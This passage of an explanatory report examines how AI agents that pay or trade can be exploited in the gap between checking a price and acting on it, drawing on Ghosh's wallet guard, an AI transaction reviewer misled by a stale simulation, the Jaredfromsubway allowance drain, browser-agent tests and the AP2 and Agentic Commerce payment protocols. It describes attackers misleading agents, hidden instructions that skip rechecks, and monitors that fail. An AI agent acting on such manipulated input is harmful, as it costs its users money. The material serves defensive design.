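Ghosh proves that any transaction that executes through the guard complies with the value policy, whatever happened on the blockchain after the check. This assumes that the guard alone controls the key, that the tokens report balances accurately and that real prices lie within the 0.5% range. The proof covers only assets that the guard tracks.

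The assumption about prices becomes less reliable the longer a transaction waits. The post-conditions Ghosh lists cover balances, payments, allowances and ownership, but not time. Like a trader's fixed minimum, they become outdated if the price rises during a long wait. An agent's wallet therefore also needs a deadline the agent can't extend, which would be simple to add to the guard's conditions.

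The checks added a median of about 41,000 units of gas to a transaction, or 46%. At late-November network prices, that gas cost less than half a cent. The guard took a median of 0.16 seconds to decide, which hardly matters for an agent that pays invoices but could matter for one that competes on speed.

### How this differs from a minimum output

Ghosh's post-conditions do for the whole wallet roughly what a minimum output does for one swap. Ghosh describes four differences:

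| | Minimum output | Proof-Gated Signing |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The bought token in one swap | Every balance the guard tracks |
| Chosen by | Whoever writes the transaction, here the agent | The guard |
| Connection to the owner's policy | None | The guard proves that meeting the conditions satisfies the policy |
| Other conditions it can express | None | What payees receive, which allowances remain, who owns contracts |

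The first difference matters when an agent proposes several actions together. If an attacker gets the agent to add a small transfer to a legitimate swap, the swap still meets its minimum output.

The fourth matters for payments. In one test, the agent paid an approved payee in a token whose owner raised the transfer fee after the check. The wallet sent exactly the amount it had in the simulation, so its own balances showed no problem. But the payee received only 10% to 70% of the money, and the wallet reverted the payment because it also checked the payee's balance.

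Ghosh added this check after an outside audit of the first draft, which had counted the amount the agent meant to pay instead of the amount that arrived. Without the check, all ten attacks of this kind succeeded.

An attacker can read the post-conditions in a pending transaction, just as a bot can read a minimum output. Ghosh tested this with bots that traded ahead of the agent's swap as far as the conditions allowed. No attack was profitable in the ten cases tested, whereas without a guard the bots took between $13,300 and $32,300 each time.

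Ghosh attributes this to the pool's 0.3% fee and the 1% tolerance. That explanation seems incomplete because, ignoring network fees, the formula given earlier implies that a swap worth attacking without a minimum is also worth a smaller attack within a 1% tolerance. The guard may have fallen back to zero tolerance for these swaps, leaving the bots nothing to take. Ghosh warns that in other conditions a bot could take up to about the full tolerance, so an owner should choose it with attackers in mind.

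### Results on 260 scenarios

Ghosh tested the system on 260 scripted scenarios, 140 harmful and 120 harmless. A scenario counted as harmful if, without any defence, value would move to an attacker or be destroyed, or the attacker would gain control of one of the wallet's contracts. This definition doesn't refer to the guard's policy, so the guard couldn't score well just by enforcing its own rules.

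| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented | Harmless scenarios passed | Value lost to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 140 | 120 of 120 | $12.18 million |
| Simulation alone | 81 (57.9%) | 117 (97.5%) | $855,000 |
| Allowlist | 100 (71.4%) | 100 (83.3%) | $558,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing without the payee check | 121 (86.4%) | 117 (97.5%) | $80,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing | 131 (93.6%) | 117 (97.5%) | $42,000 |

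"Simulation alone" is a strong version of that defence because it includes the guard's rules and loss limits. It lacks only the post-conditions, so they account for the difference between 81 and 131.

All 50 additional cases involved state drift. Simulation alone stopped none of them, because each transaction looked harmless when the guard checked it. With the post-conditions, the attacker gained nothing in any of the 50. The wallet reverted 40 of the transactions, and the other ten were the swaps that bots couldn't profitably attack.

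The allowlist stopped only ten of the 50, all of them attacks through an upgradeable pool that wasn't on the list. If the owner had approved that pool before its code changed, the allowlist would have let those ten through too.

The three harmless transactions that the guard refused were swaps of about $100,000 to $117,000 with a high price impact. Their actual cost was 2.2% to 2.6%, below the 3% limit, but the guard also has to allow for errors in its reference prices. For a $100,000 swap that costs 2.2%, the worst-case loss is $3,189, which exceeds the limit of $3,040.

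The percentages are weak evidence of how the system would perform against real attackers, because Ghosh designed both the guard and the tests, using simplified contracts and scripted attacks. Simulation alone would have looked much worse if half of the harmful scenarios, instead of about a third, had involved state drift. The results for each kind of attack are more informative because they show which check stopped it. Nobody has yet measured how often real transactions drift between simulation and execution, and Ghosh considers that measurement the most valuable next step.

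### The slow drain

In all nine harmful scenarios that got past the guard, the misled agent traded 20 to 30 times in a pool that belonged to the attacker. The pool paid 1.5% less than a fair quote and also charged the usual 0.3% fee, so each swap lost about 1.8%. That is within the 3% limit, so a check that evaluates each transaction separately would not block it.

Only the session budget stopped these attacks. The guard adds up the wallet's losses and refuses any transaction that could take the total above $5,000. The attacker gained between $4,530 and $4,760 in each of the nine cases, compared with $5,700 to $10,800 without a guard. In a tenth case, the first swap already exceeded the 3% limit.

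A stricter limit per transaction would catch this attack but would block many honest trades. With a limit of 1.5%, the possible error in the reference prices would use up about 1% and the pool's fee another 0.3%, leaving only about 0.2% for price impact on a large swap. The policy's fixed $25 allowance also means that a $25 swap could lose everything and still pass.

The budget can also refuse honest transactions, because their fees and price impact count towards it. In five sessions of 40 random honest transactions each, the guard passed 183 of the 200. The budget caused nine of the 17 refusals, and those nine came after 23 to 31 transactions. When pool prices could move away from the guard's fixed reference prices, only 155 passed.

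The budget also limits the size of a single trade. Even at the market price less a 0.3% fee, a swap of about $385,000 has a worst-case loss of $5,000, so the guard would block anything larger. Ghosh suggests making the budget grow with the volume traded or counting only losses beyond the expected cost of trading.

Each new session starts with a full budget. An attacker who can mislead the agent in ten sessions could take nearly $50,000, so the owner should decide when a new session begins. A limit over a rolling period, like MetaMask's 24 hours, would avoid this problem if it counted losses instead of the full amount the agent trades.

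### Why a clean simulation misled an AI reviewer

Owners could also have a second AI model review each transaction before the wallet signs it. Ghosh tested this with Claude Opus 5.5 on 120 of the scenarios, half of them harmful. The reviewer was given the agent's task and proposed actions, and in a second round also the simulated result. It prevented 58.3% of the attacks in each round, while Proof-Gated Signing prevented 93.3% of the same attacks.

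The overall rate stayed the same because the simulation helped with some attacks and hurt with others. The table shows the number of correct decisions in four kinds of scenario, with five cases of each:

| Scenario | Reviewer alone | Reviewer with simulation | Proof-Gated Signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake pool that pays out almost nothing | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Pool whose code changes after the check | 3 | 0 | 5 |
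| Swap with a minimum of zero, then a sandwich attack | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Harmless swap with a minimum of zero | 0 | 4 | 5 |

The fake pool's code was already rigged when the check ran, so the simulation exposed it. In the second row, the attacker changed the pool's code only after the check, so the simulation ran the old code and correctly showed a fair trade. The reviewer approved the transaction in all five cases when given that result, compared with two of the five without it.

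The reviewer treated an accurate preview of the old code as evidence of what would happen later. Three changed decisions in five cases could be chance, and a different model or differently worded instructions might do better. But people can easily make the same error when they see "you will receive 9.960 Y" in their wallet. A preview is good evidence only if nothing important can change before execution, so a reviewer should also know whether somebody can still replace the contract's code.

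An AI reviewer can still add a check that the guard lacks. Without the simulation, it objected to every swap with a minimum of zero, including harmless ones, before any attack had begun. That is a reasonable precaution when nothing else enforces a limit, but the guard can let such swaps through because it adds its own minimum.

### The allowances Jaredfromsubway left open

On 20 June 2026, an attacker took about $7.5 million from Jaredfromsubway, a bot that finds and executes trades without a person approving each one. The bot is known for sandwich attacks, and *Infamous Front-Running Crypto Bot 'Jaredfromsubway' Gets Tricked and Drained for $7.5M* (Torpey, 2026) cites an estimate that it carried out about 70% of those on Ethereum between November 2024 and October 2025.

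The attacker set up imitation tokens and pools that seemed to offer small arbitrage profits. To trade there, the bot had to grant the attacker's contracts allowances to spend its real tokens. In the early trades, the contracts used up these allowances and the bot made a small profit. In later, larger trades, the bot still profited, but the contracts left the allowances unused. The attacker then used all the open allowances in a single transaction to withdraw the bot's ether and dollar-backed tokens.

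Leftover token allowances were the direct cause of the jaredfromsubway bot's loss. BlockSec's *~$18M Lost* (2026) and CertiK's *JaredFromSubway MEV bot Incident Analysis* both conclude that the bot never checked whether its allowances had been used and never revoked what remained. The amounts fit this explanation. According to The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot* (2026), a developer known as banteg found 16 open allowances of about 92.16 WETH each, which together match the 1,474.58 WETH that the attacker took.

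No minimum output could have prevented this. In one of the early trades, the bot paid in about 0.602 WETH and received 0.603 WETH, so the trade would have met even a minimum equal to its input. The final withdrawal wasn't a swap and had no minimum. A deadline on the trades wouldn't have helped either, because an ordinary allowance stays open until somebody uses or revokes it.

The usual advice to grant only the amount needed for each trade wasn't enough either. Blockaid's *The Predator Becomes the Prey* counted 423 allowances over 42 transactions, and the unused ones accumulated. BlockSec recommends checking after each trade that the other contract has used its allowance, and revoking whatever is left.

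Ghosh's guard includes such a rule, which prevents an untrusted contract from being left with an allowance. This case also shows why the wallet should enforce the rule at execution. The attacker could switch the contracts' behaviour just before the bot's trade ran, so an earlier simulation might have shown the allowance being used up as usual. In principle, a wallet with Ghosh's post-conditions would have detected the leftover allowance at the end of the trade and reverted the trade, but Ghosh didn't test the design on this attack.

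Circle's wallets offer partial protection. They count each USDC or EURC allowance in full towards the spending cap when the agent grants it, so hundreds of large allowances would soon have reached the cap. But Circle's policies don't revoke existing allowances, and the contracts that hold those allowances can use them without passing Circle's checks.

Blockaid, which sells a service that checks transactions before signing, says the service would have blocked the first of these allowances. The company reports that it had marked the attacker's contracts as malicious before the final withdrawal, but the bot had granted its first allowance many hours earlier, so the service might not have blocked it. An allowlist would have, but a bot that makes its money from unfamiliar tokens could hardly use one.

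Accounts of the incident differ on the size of the loss and how long the attacker prepared. BlockSec puts the total loss at about $15 million, based on a claim by an X account that uses the bot's name. The Block found signs that the account belongs to an impersonator, and no security firm has traced more than about $7.5 million. Press reports say that the attacker prepared the trap over several weeks, whereas CertiK describes a wait of nearly a day. The block numbers support CertiK's account, since the bot's first trade and the final withdrawal were 6,271 blocks apart, or about 21 hours.

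## What carries over to other agents that act on changing quotes?

An exchange contract checks the minimum output and the deadline in the same transaction that moves the tokens. Most services that software agents use don't work this way. An agent that books flights may read a fare on one page, get a person's approval, and pay several minutes later. The approval limits the payment only if somebody checks the final price against the approved fare.

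Security researchers call this delay the gap between time of check and time of use. In the classic example, a program with special privileges checks that a user may open a file, then opens it by name. Between the two steps, the user makes the name point to a protected file, and the program opens that one instead.

### Agents that check first and act later

There is little research on this problem in AI agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) sorted 39 papers by the kind of protection they study, and only two were mainly about this problem.

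Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, started from 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tools. They kept 66 tasks that needed at least two tool calls and judged 56 of them vulnerable, because an early call reads something that a later call assumes is unchanged. They then tried three defences on an agent that ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024:

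| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | A model rewords the request to discourage plans that check first and act later | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
| Monitoring | Software stops the agent before it completes a pair of calls that GPT-4o has marked as risky | Detected 14% of the agent's vulnerable plans |
| Fused tools | One function makes both calls, with no reasoning by the model in between | The average gap fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |

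With all three defences, the share of runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% is hard to reconcile with the finding that 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable. It probably counts only what the monitor detected, since 14% of 55 is about eight, which is 12% of 66. The real share may therefore have hardly changed. Fusing the tools produced the clearest gain, but it only shortened the gap and did not remove it.

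### Pages that change before the click

In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten agents that operate a web browser, using five real websites and nine pages they built to change while the agent is deciding what to do. In one case, the user tells the agent to buy a ticket if it costs at most $600. The page shows $500 when the agent reads it and $700 by the time the agent clicks.

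All ten agents failed this case and every other case in which a price, a stock level or a time limit changed. Seven also clicked on the wrong thing when the layout moved. The other three avoided that mistake because they found buttons through the page's code instead of by their position on the screen. They still failed the ticket case because they clicked the intended button after the price had changed.

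Warning the agent in its instructions made no measurable difference. Software that watches the page from the moment the agent reads it did work. Just before the click, the software checks whether anything relevant has changed, and if so, it cancels the click and alerts the user. This blocked all 14 cases, each run ten times, and added less than 0.05 seconds per step. But a harmless change, such as a new advertisement, can also stop the agent.

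Rechecking left a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the agent's last check and its click, compared with roughly ten seconds without a recheck. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could close this gap by letting an agent submit an action with a precondition, so that the browser acts only if the precondition still holds.

### A $400 fare

Suppose a person approves a $400 fare and lets the agent pay up to $408 within ten minutes. The tolerance is 2%, and the $408 is equivalent to the maximum input in a swap with a fixed output.

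The agent could read the fare again just before paying. If the fare changes at random about once an hour, the chance of a change depends on the length of the gap:

| Gap | Chance that the fare changes |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 15% |
| 10 seconds | 0.28% |
| 0.13 seconds | 0.004% |

A late recheck therefore catches almost all ordinary price changes, but it does not protect against a seller who sets the price after receiving the payment request. The page can show $400 until the click, and the seller's server can then charge $430. Even a precondition that the browser enforces would not prevent this.

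The alternative is to send the limit with the payment and have the seller or the payment service refuse any charge that breaks it:

| What happens | Agent rechecks the fare | Limit enforced as part of the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Fare rises to $404 before the recheck | Pays $404 | Pays $404 |
| Fare rises to $430 before the recheck | Doesn't pay | Payment refused |
| Fare rises to $430 after the recheck | Pays $430 | Payment refused |
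| A hidden instruction makes the agent skip the recheck | Pays any price | Payment refused above $408 |
| The request arrives two minutes late | Pays | Payment refused |

Only the enforced limit closes the gap. A seller that checks its own charges may make mistakes or cheat, but a payment service can refuse a charge above the limit whatever the seller's server does. The recheck is still worth doing, since it avoids failed payments and can catch changes that a payment service doesn't check, such as a different departure time.

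### Limits in two payment protocols

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. Its authorizations are signed messages called mandates. If the buyer is present, they approve the exact purchase. Otherwise they sign an open mandate with limits, and the agent later signs a closed mandate for one purchase within those limits.

An open mandate can carry a maximum amount and an expiry time. AP2's *Payment Mandate* marks the expiry as optional and lists the amount range as one of several limits a mandate may include. In its example, the buyer authorizes up to $200 for one hour and the agent spends $199. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task.

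The company that supplies the payment credential must check these limits before releasing it, and so must the card network if one is involved. The seller's payment processor must then check that the credential belongs to this purchase, because the seller could otherwise use it for a different charge. AP2 requires deterministic code for all such checks, so nobody can bypass them by manipulating a language model.

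The AP2 specification defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, so $408 is written as 40800, but the short example beside the definition gives a maximum of 100.50. A developer who followed that example and wrote 408 would authorize only $4.08, and the purchase would fail. The opposite mistake is worse, because software that read 40800 as dollars would allow a charge of up to $40,800.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI documents for purchases in ChatGPT, is stricter about what an authorization must contain. Its *Delegate payment* requires every payment token to have a maximum amount, a currency, an expiry time, a seller and a checkout session. Each token is valid for only one purchase.

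According to OpenAI's *Agentic Commerce*, OpenAI sets the token's maximum and expiry based on what the user has selected, and the seller's payment service issues the token. Stripe was the first payment service to support this. A Stripe token stops working once it reaches its maximum or expires, and the agent can revoke it at any time, which is much easier than cancelling a pending swap. In OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, the call that completes a purchase contains payment data and optional buyer details but no expected total, so the token's maximum is the only price limit in that request.

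| | AP2, buyer absent | Agentic Commerce Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum amount | Optional | Required |
| Expiry | Optional | Required |
| Who approves or sets the limits | The buyer approves them | The agent's operator, from the buyer's selection |
| Who enforces the maximum | The credential's supplier and any card network | The payment service |
| Limit across several purchases | Optional total budget | None in the token |

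In both protocols, one company can have several roles. An AP2 agent's operator may also supply the payment credential. OpenAI lets large sellers that store card details themselves connect without a separate payment service. Such a seller would apparently enforce the limit on its own charges.

### Exact match or tolerance

Web services have long had another way to tie an action to an earlier check. A server can tag each version of a record, and a program that wants to change the record sends the tag back in an If-Match header. If the record has changed since the program read it, the tags differ and the server refuses the request.

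An airline could use this for fares. The agent would send the tag of the $400 offer with its booking, and any change to the offer would stop the purchase. A ceiling of $408 gives different results:

| Change after approval | Exact match | Ceiling of $408 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Buys at $400 | Buys at $400 |
| Fare rises to $404 | Refuses | Buys at $404 |
| Fare falls to $390 | Refuses | Buys at $390 |
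| Fare rises to $430 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Fare stays at $400 but is no longer refundable | Refuses | Buys |
| Airline corrects a spelling mistake in the offer | Refuses | Buys |

An exact match suits terms that should not change at all, while a ceiling suits a price that changes often and is a problem only if it rises. Requiring an exact match would make many swaps fail in a busy liquidity pool, because every trade changes the reserves. The browser software that Jiang and colleagues tested has the same weakness on pages that keep updating.

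AP2 uses both methods. The buyer's open mandate allows any price up to $408. The seller then signs an offer at, say, $404, and the agent's closed mandate includes a hash of that exact offer. The seller has to confirm that the hash matches before completing the sale. The price can therefore vary while the agent shops, but it can't change once the agent has accepted the offer.

### A seller who sees the ceiling

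A seller who knows the agent may pay $408 has little reason to charge $400. This is the same problem as a public minimum output, except that the seller takes the difference instead of a bot.

Stripe shows sellers the token's maximum amount and expiry time, as described in *The Shared Payment Granted Token object*. But in Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the agent sets the maximum to the purchase total, so the seller learns nothing it could exploit. With zero tolerance, a fare that rises to $404 needs a new approval. If half of all fare changes are increases, that would happen in about 8% of purchases that take the full ten minutes. Asking the buyer again in those cases is probably better than risking $8 on every purchase.

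AP2 can hide the ceiling from the seller. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the payment mandate goes to the credential provider, the card network and the payment processor, while the seller gets a separate mandate about the items. The seller also has to sign its price before the agent authorizes the payment. The seller learns the ceiling, however, if it processes its own payments or if the agent mentions the ceiling while negotiating. A seller can also search for the ceiling by asking for $412, then $410, then $408, so the agent should give up after a few refusals.

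The expiry limits how long a seller can wait for a better offer. Stripe's example token is valid for 24 hours. During that time, a seller with such a token for a $408 seat has a free option, as with a swap that has no deadline, because it can either charge the token or sell to somebody who offers more.

### Twenty purchases

An extra $8 may not matter to the buyer, but an agent that makes 20 such purchases at the ceiling spends $160 more than quoted. Each payment is within its limit, so no check on a single payment will catch this.

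AP2's budget caps total spending. The credential's supplier adds up the payments and refuses any that would push the total over the budget. Suppose the buyer expects to buy 20 tickets at $400 each, or $8,000 in all, and sets a budget of $8,040. If sellers always charge $408, the first 19 tickets cost $7,752, which is $152 more than expected, and the remaining $288 is not enough for the last one.

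A budget for the excess over the quotes works better, like the session budget in a wallet that Ghosh designed, which counts losses:

| Limit besides the $408 ceiling | Purchases at $408 | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | $160 |
| $8,040 in total | 19, then the last one fails | $152 |
| $40 above the quotes | 5 | $40 |

After five purchases at $408, the agent could still buy the other 15 tickets, but only at the quoted price or less. The payment service could enforce this only if it received each quote as well as each charge. Neither AP2's budget nor the Agentic Commerce Protocol's token includes the original quote.

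An agent's past spending must also still count when its limit changes. Dakota, whose payment service also uses mandates, found that replacing a mandate to raise its limit gave the agent a fresh budget. Dakota now lets the buyer amend the mandate and keeps counting what the agent has already spent. An agent that has spent 9,000 of a monthly limit of 10,000 has 11,000 left after the limit is raised to 20,000.

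### Retries with a wider limit

If the fare has risen to $412, the payment fails and the agent may try again. An agent that doubles its tolerance after each failure raises the ceiling from $408 to $416, $432 and $464, but the buyer approved only $408. A seller who notices the pattern can reject early payments and wait for a higher one.

The same thing can happen without any change in the percentage. Suppose the agent gets a new quote after each failure and allows 2% above it. If each quote equals the previous ceiling, the tenth ceiling is

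$400 × 1.02¹⁰ = $488

Every attempt stays within a 2% tolerance, but the last one is 22% above the fare the buyer saw. The agent can also restart the ten minutes with each attempt, so the deadline no longer limits how long it can keep trying. When it retries, the agent should therefore keep the original ceiling and deadline, and it should need a new approval for a higher price.

A signed AP2 mandate lets the agent authorize purchases only within limits the buyer has approved. In the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the agent's operator requests the payment token and sets its spending limit, so the buyer has to trust the operator not to request another token with a higher limit.

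Retries can also cause double payments. AP2 forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. But this rule relies on the agent, which may be misled, so the credential's supplier should also track what it has already approved.

### When the first fare is poor

If another airline sells an equivalent seat for $250, the approval still lets the agent pay $408. The ceiling limits the loss from later price changes to $8, but it doesn't stop the buyer from missing the $150 saving. The March 2026 trade failed in the same way because its minimum was calculated from a terrible quote.

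An independent reference price helps here too. The agent could collect fares from several other sellers and refuse to pay more than 10% above the cheapest comparable fare, a limit of $275 in this case. If the agent might be misled, software outside it should do the comparison, because an attacker who controls what the agent reads could also supply the comparison fares.

A limit can also be based on what the purchase is worth to the buyer. AP2's documentation gives the examples of buying shoes once they cost less than $100 and two concert tickets for no more than $1,000. A bad first quote can't distort such a limit. But the limit may be far above the market price, so an agent that reveals it could pay $1,000 for tickets that normally cost $600.

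### Where the comparison breaks down

The only result that matters in a swap is the amount of the bought token, and more is always better, whereas a flight has refund rights, baggage rules and departure times as well as a price. If the buyer approved a refundable fare of $400 and the airline now offers the same seat for $395 without refunds, the new offer is under the $408 ceiling but may be worse for the buyer.

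If the buyer cancels with probability q, the refundable ticket costs 400 × (1 − q) dollars on average, and the nonrefundable ticket always costs $395. The two are equal at q = 1.25%, so a buyer who is more likely than that to cancel should prefer the refundable one. This calculation gives the right to a refund a dollar value, but that value differs from buyer to buyer, and a payment service doesn't have anyone's q.

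AP2's built-in limits on the purchase itself cover only the seller and the items. Its example includes the return policy "30-day returns" as plain text, which no rule checks. If refundable and non-refundable tickets have different item numbers, the agent's mandate can allow only the refundable one. AP2 also lets developers define new conditions if they specify how to evaluate them. "Refundable until departure" would work if sellers agreed on its meaning, but "reasonable refund terms" would not. When a seller can't tell whether an offer meets the conditions, it can ask for the buyer's direct approval.

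Many services also can't undo a partly completed action. If one pool on a swap's route fails, the whole transaction reverts. But if the agent pays for a flight and then finds the hotel full, the buyer still has the flight, even though both payments had sensible limits. Rashidi describes a system that runs an agent's commands in reversible units. In its own tests, it undid all of them. This works when one system controls everything the agent changes, but no single system controls both the airline and the hotel. The agent can reduce the risk by booking whatever it can cancel for free first and the non-refundable part last.

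Sometimes the agent doesn't know whether an action succeeded. If the connection drops during the payment, a second attempt could buy a second ticket. The Agentic Commerce Protocol deals with this by letting the agent attach a unique key to each request. If the agent repeats the request with the same key, it gets the first result again, or an error if it has changed the amount.

Other differences favour the buyer. A completed swap is final, but a seller may refund a ticket or a bank may reverse a card payment. In the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the seller handles refunds and reversed payments. AP2's signed mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute. A buyer who can cancel within a day at no charge can reasonably give the agent a wider limit than one who can't.

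A refund is still weaker than a revert. The buyer has to notice the problem in time, the seller or the bank has to agree, and the money may be unavailable for days. A refund also doesn't bring back the original offer. A buyer who cancels a $408 ticket after the fare has risen to $450 pays $42 more for a replacement.
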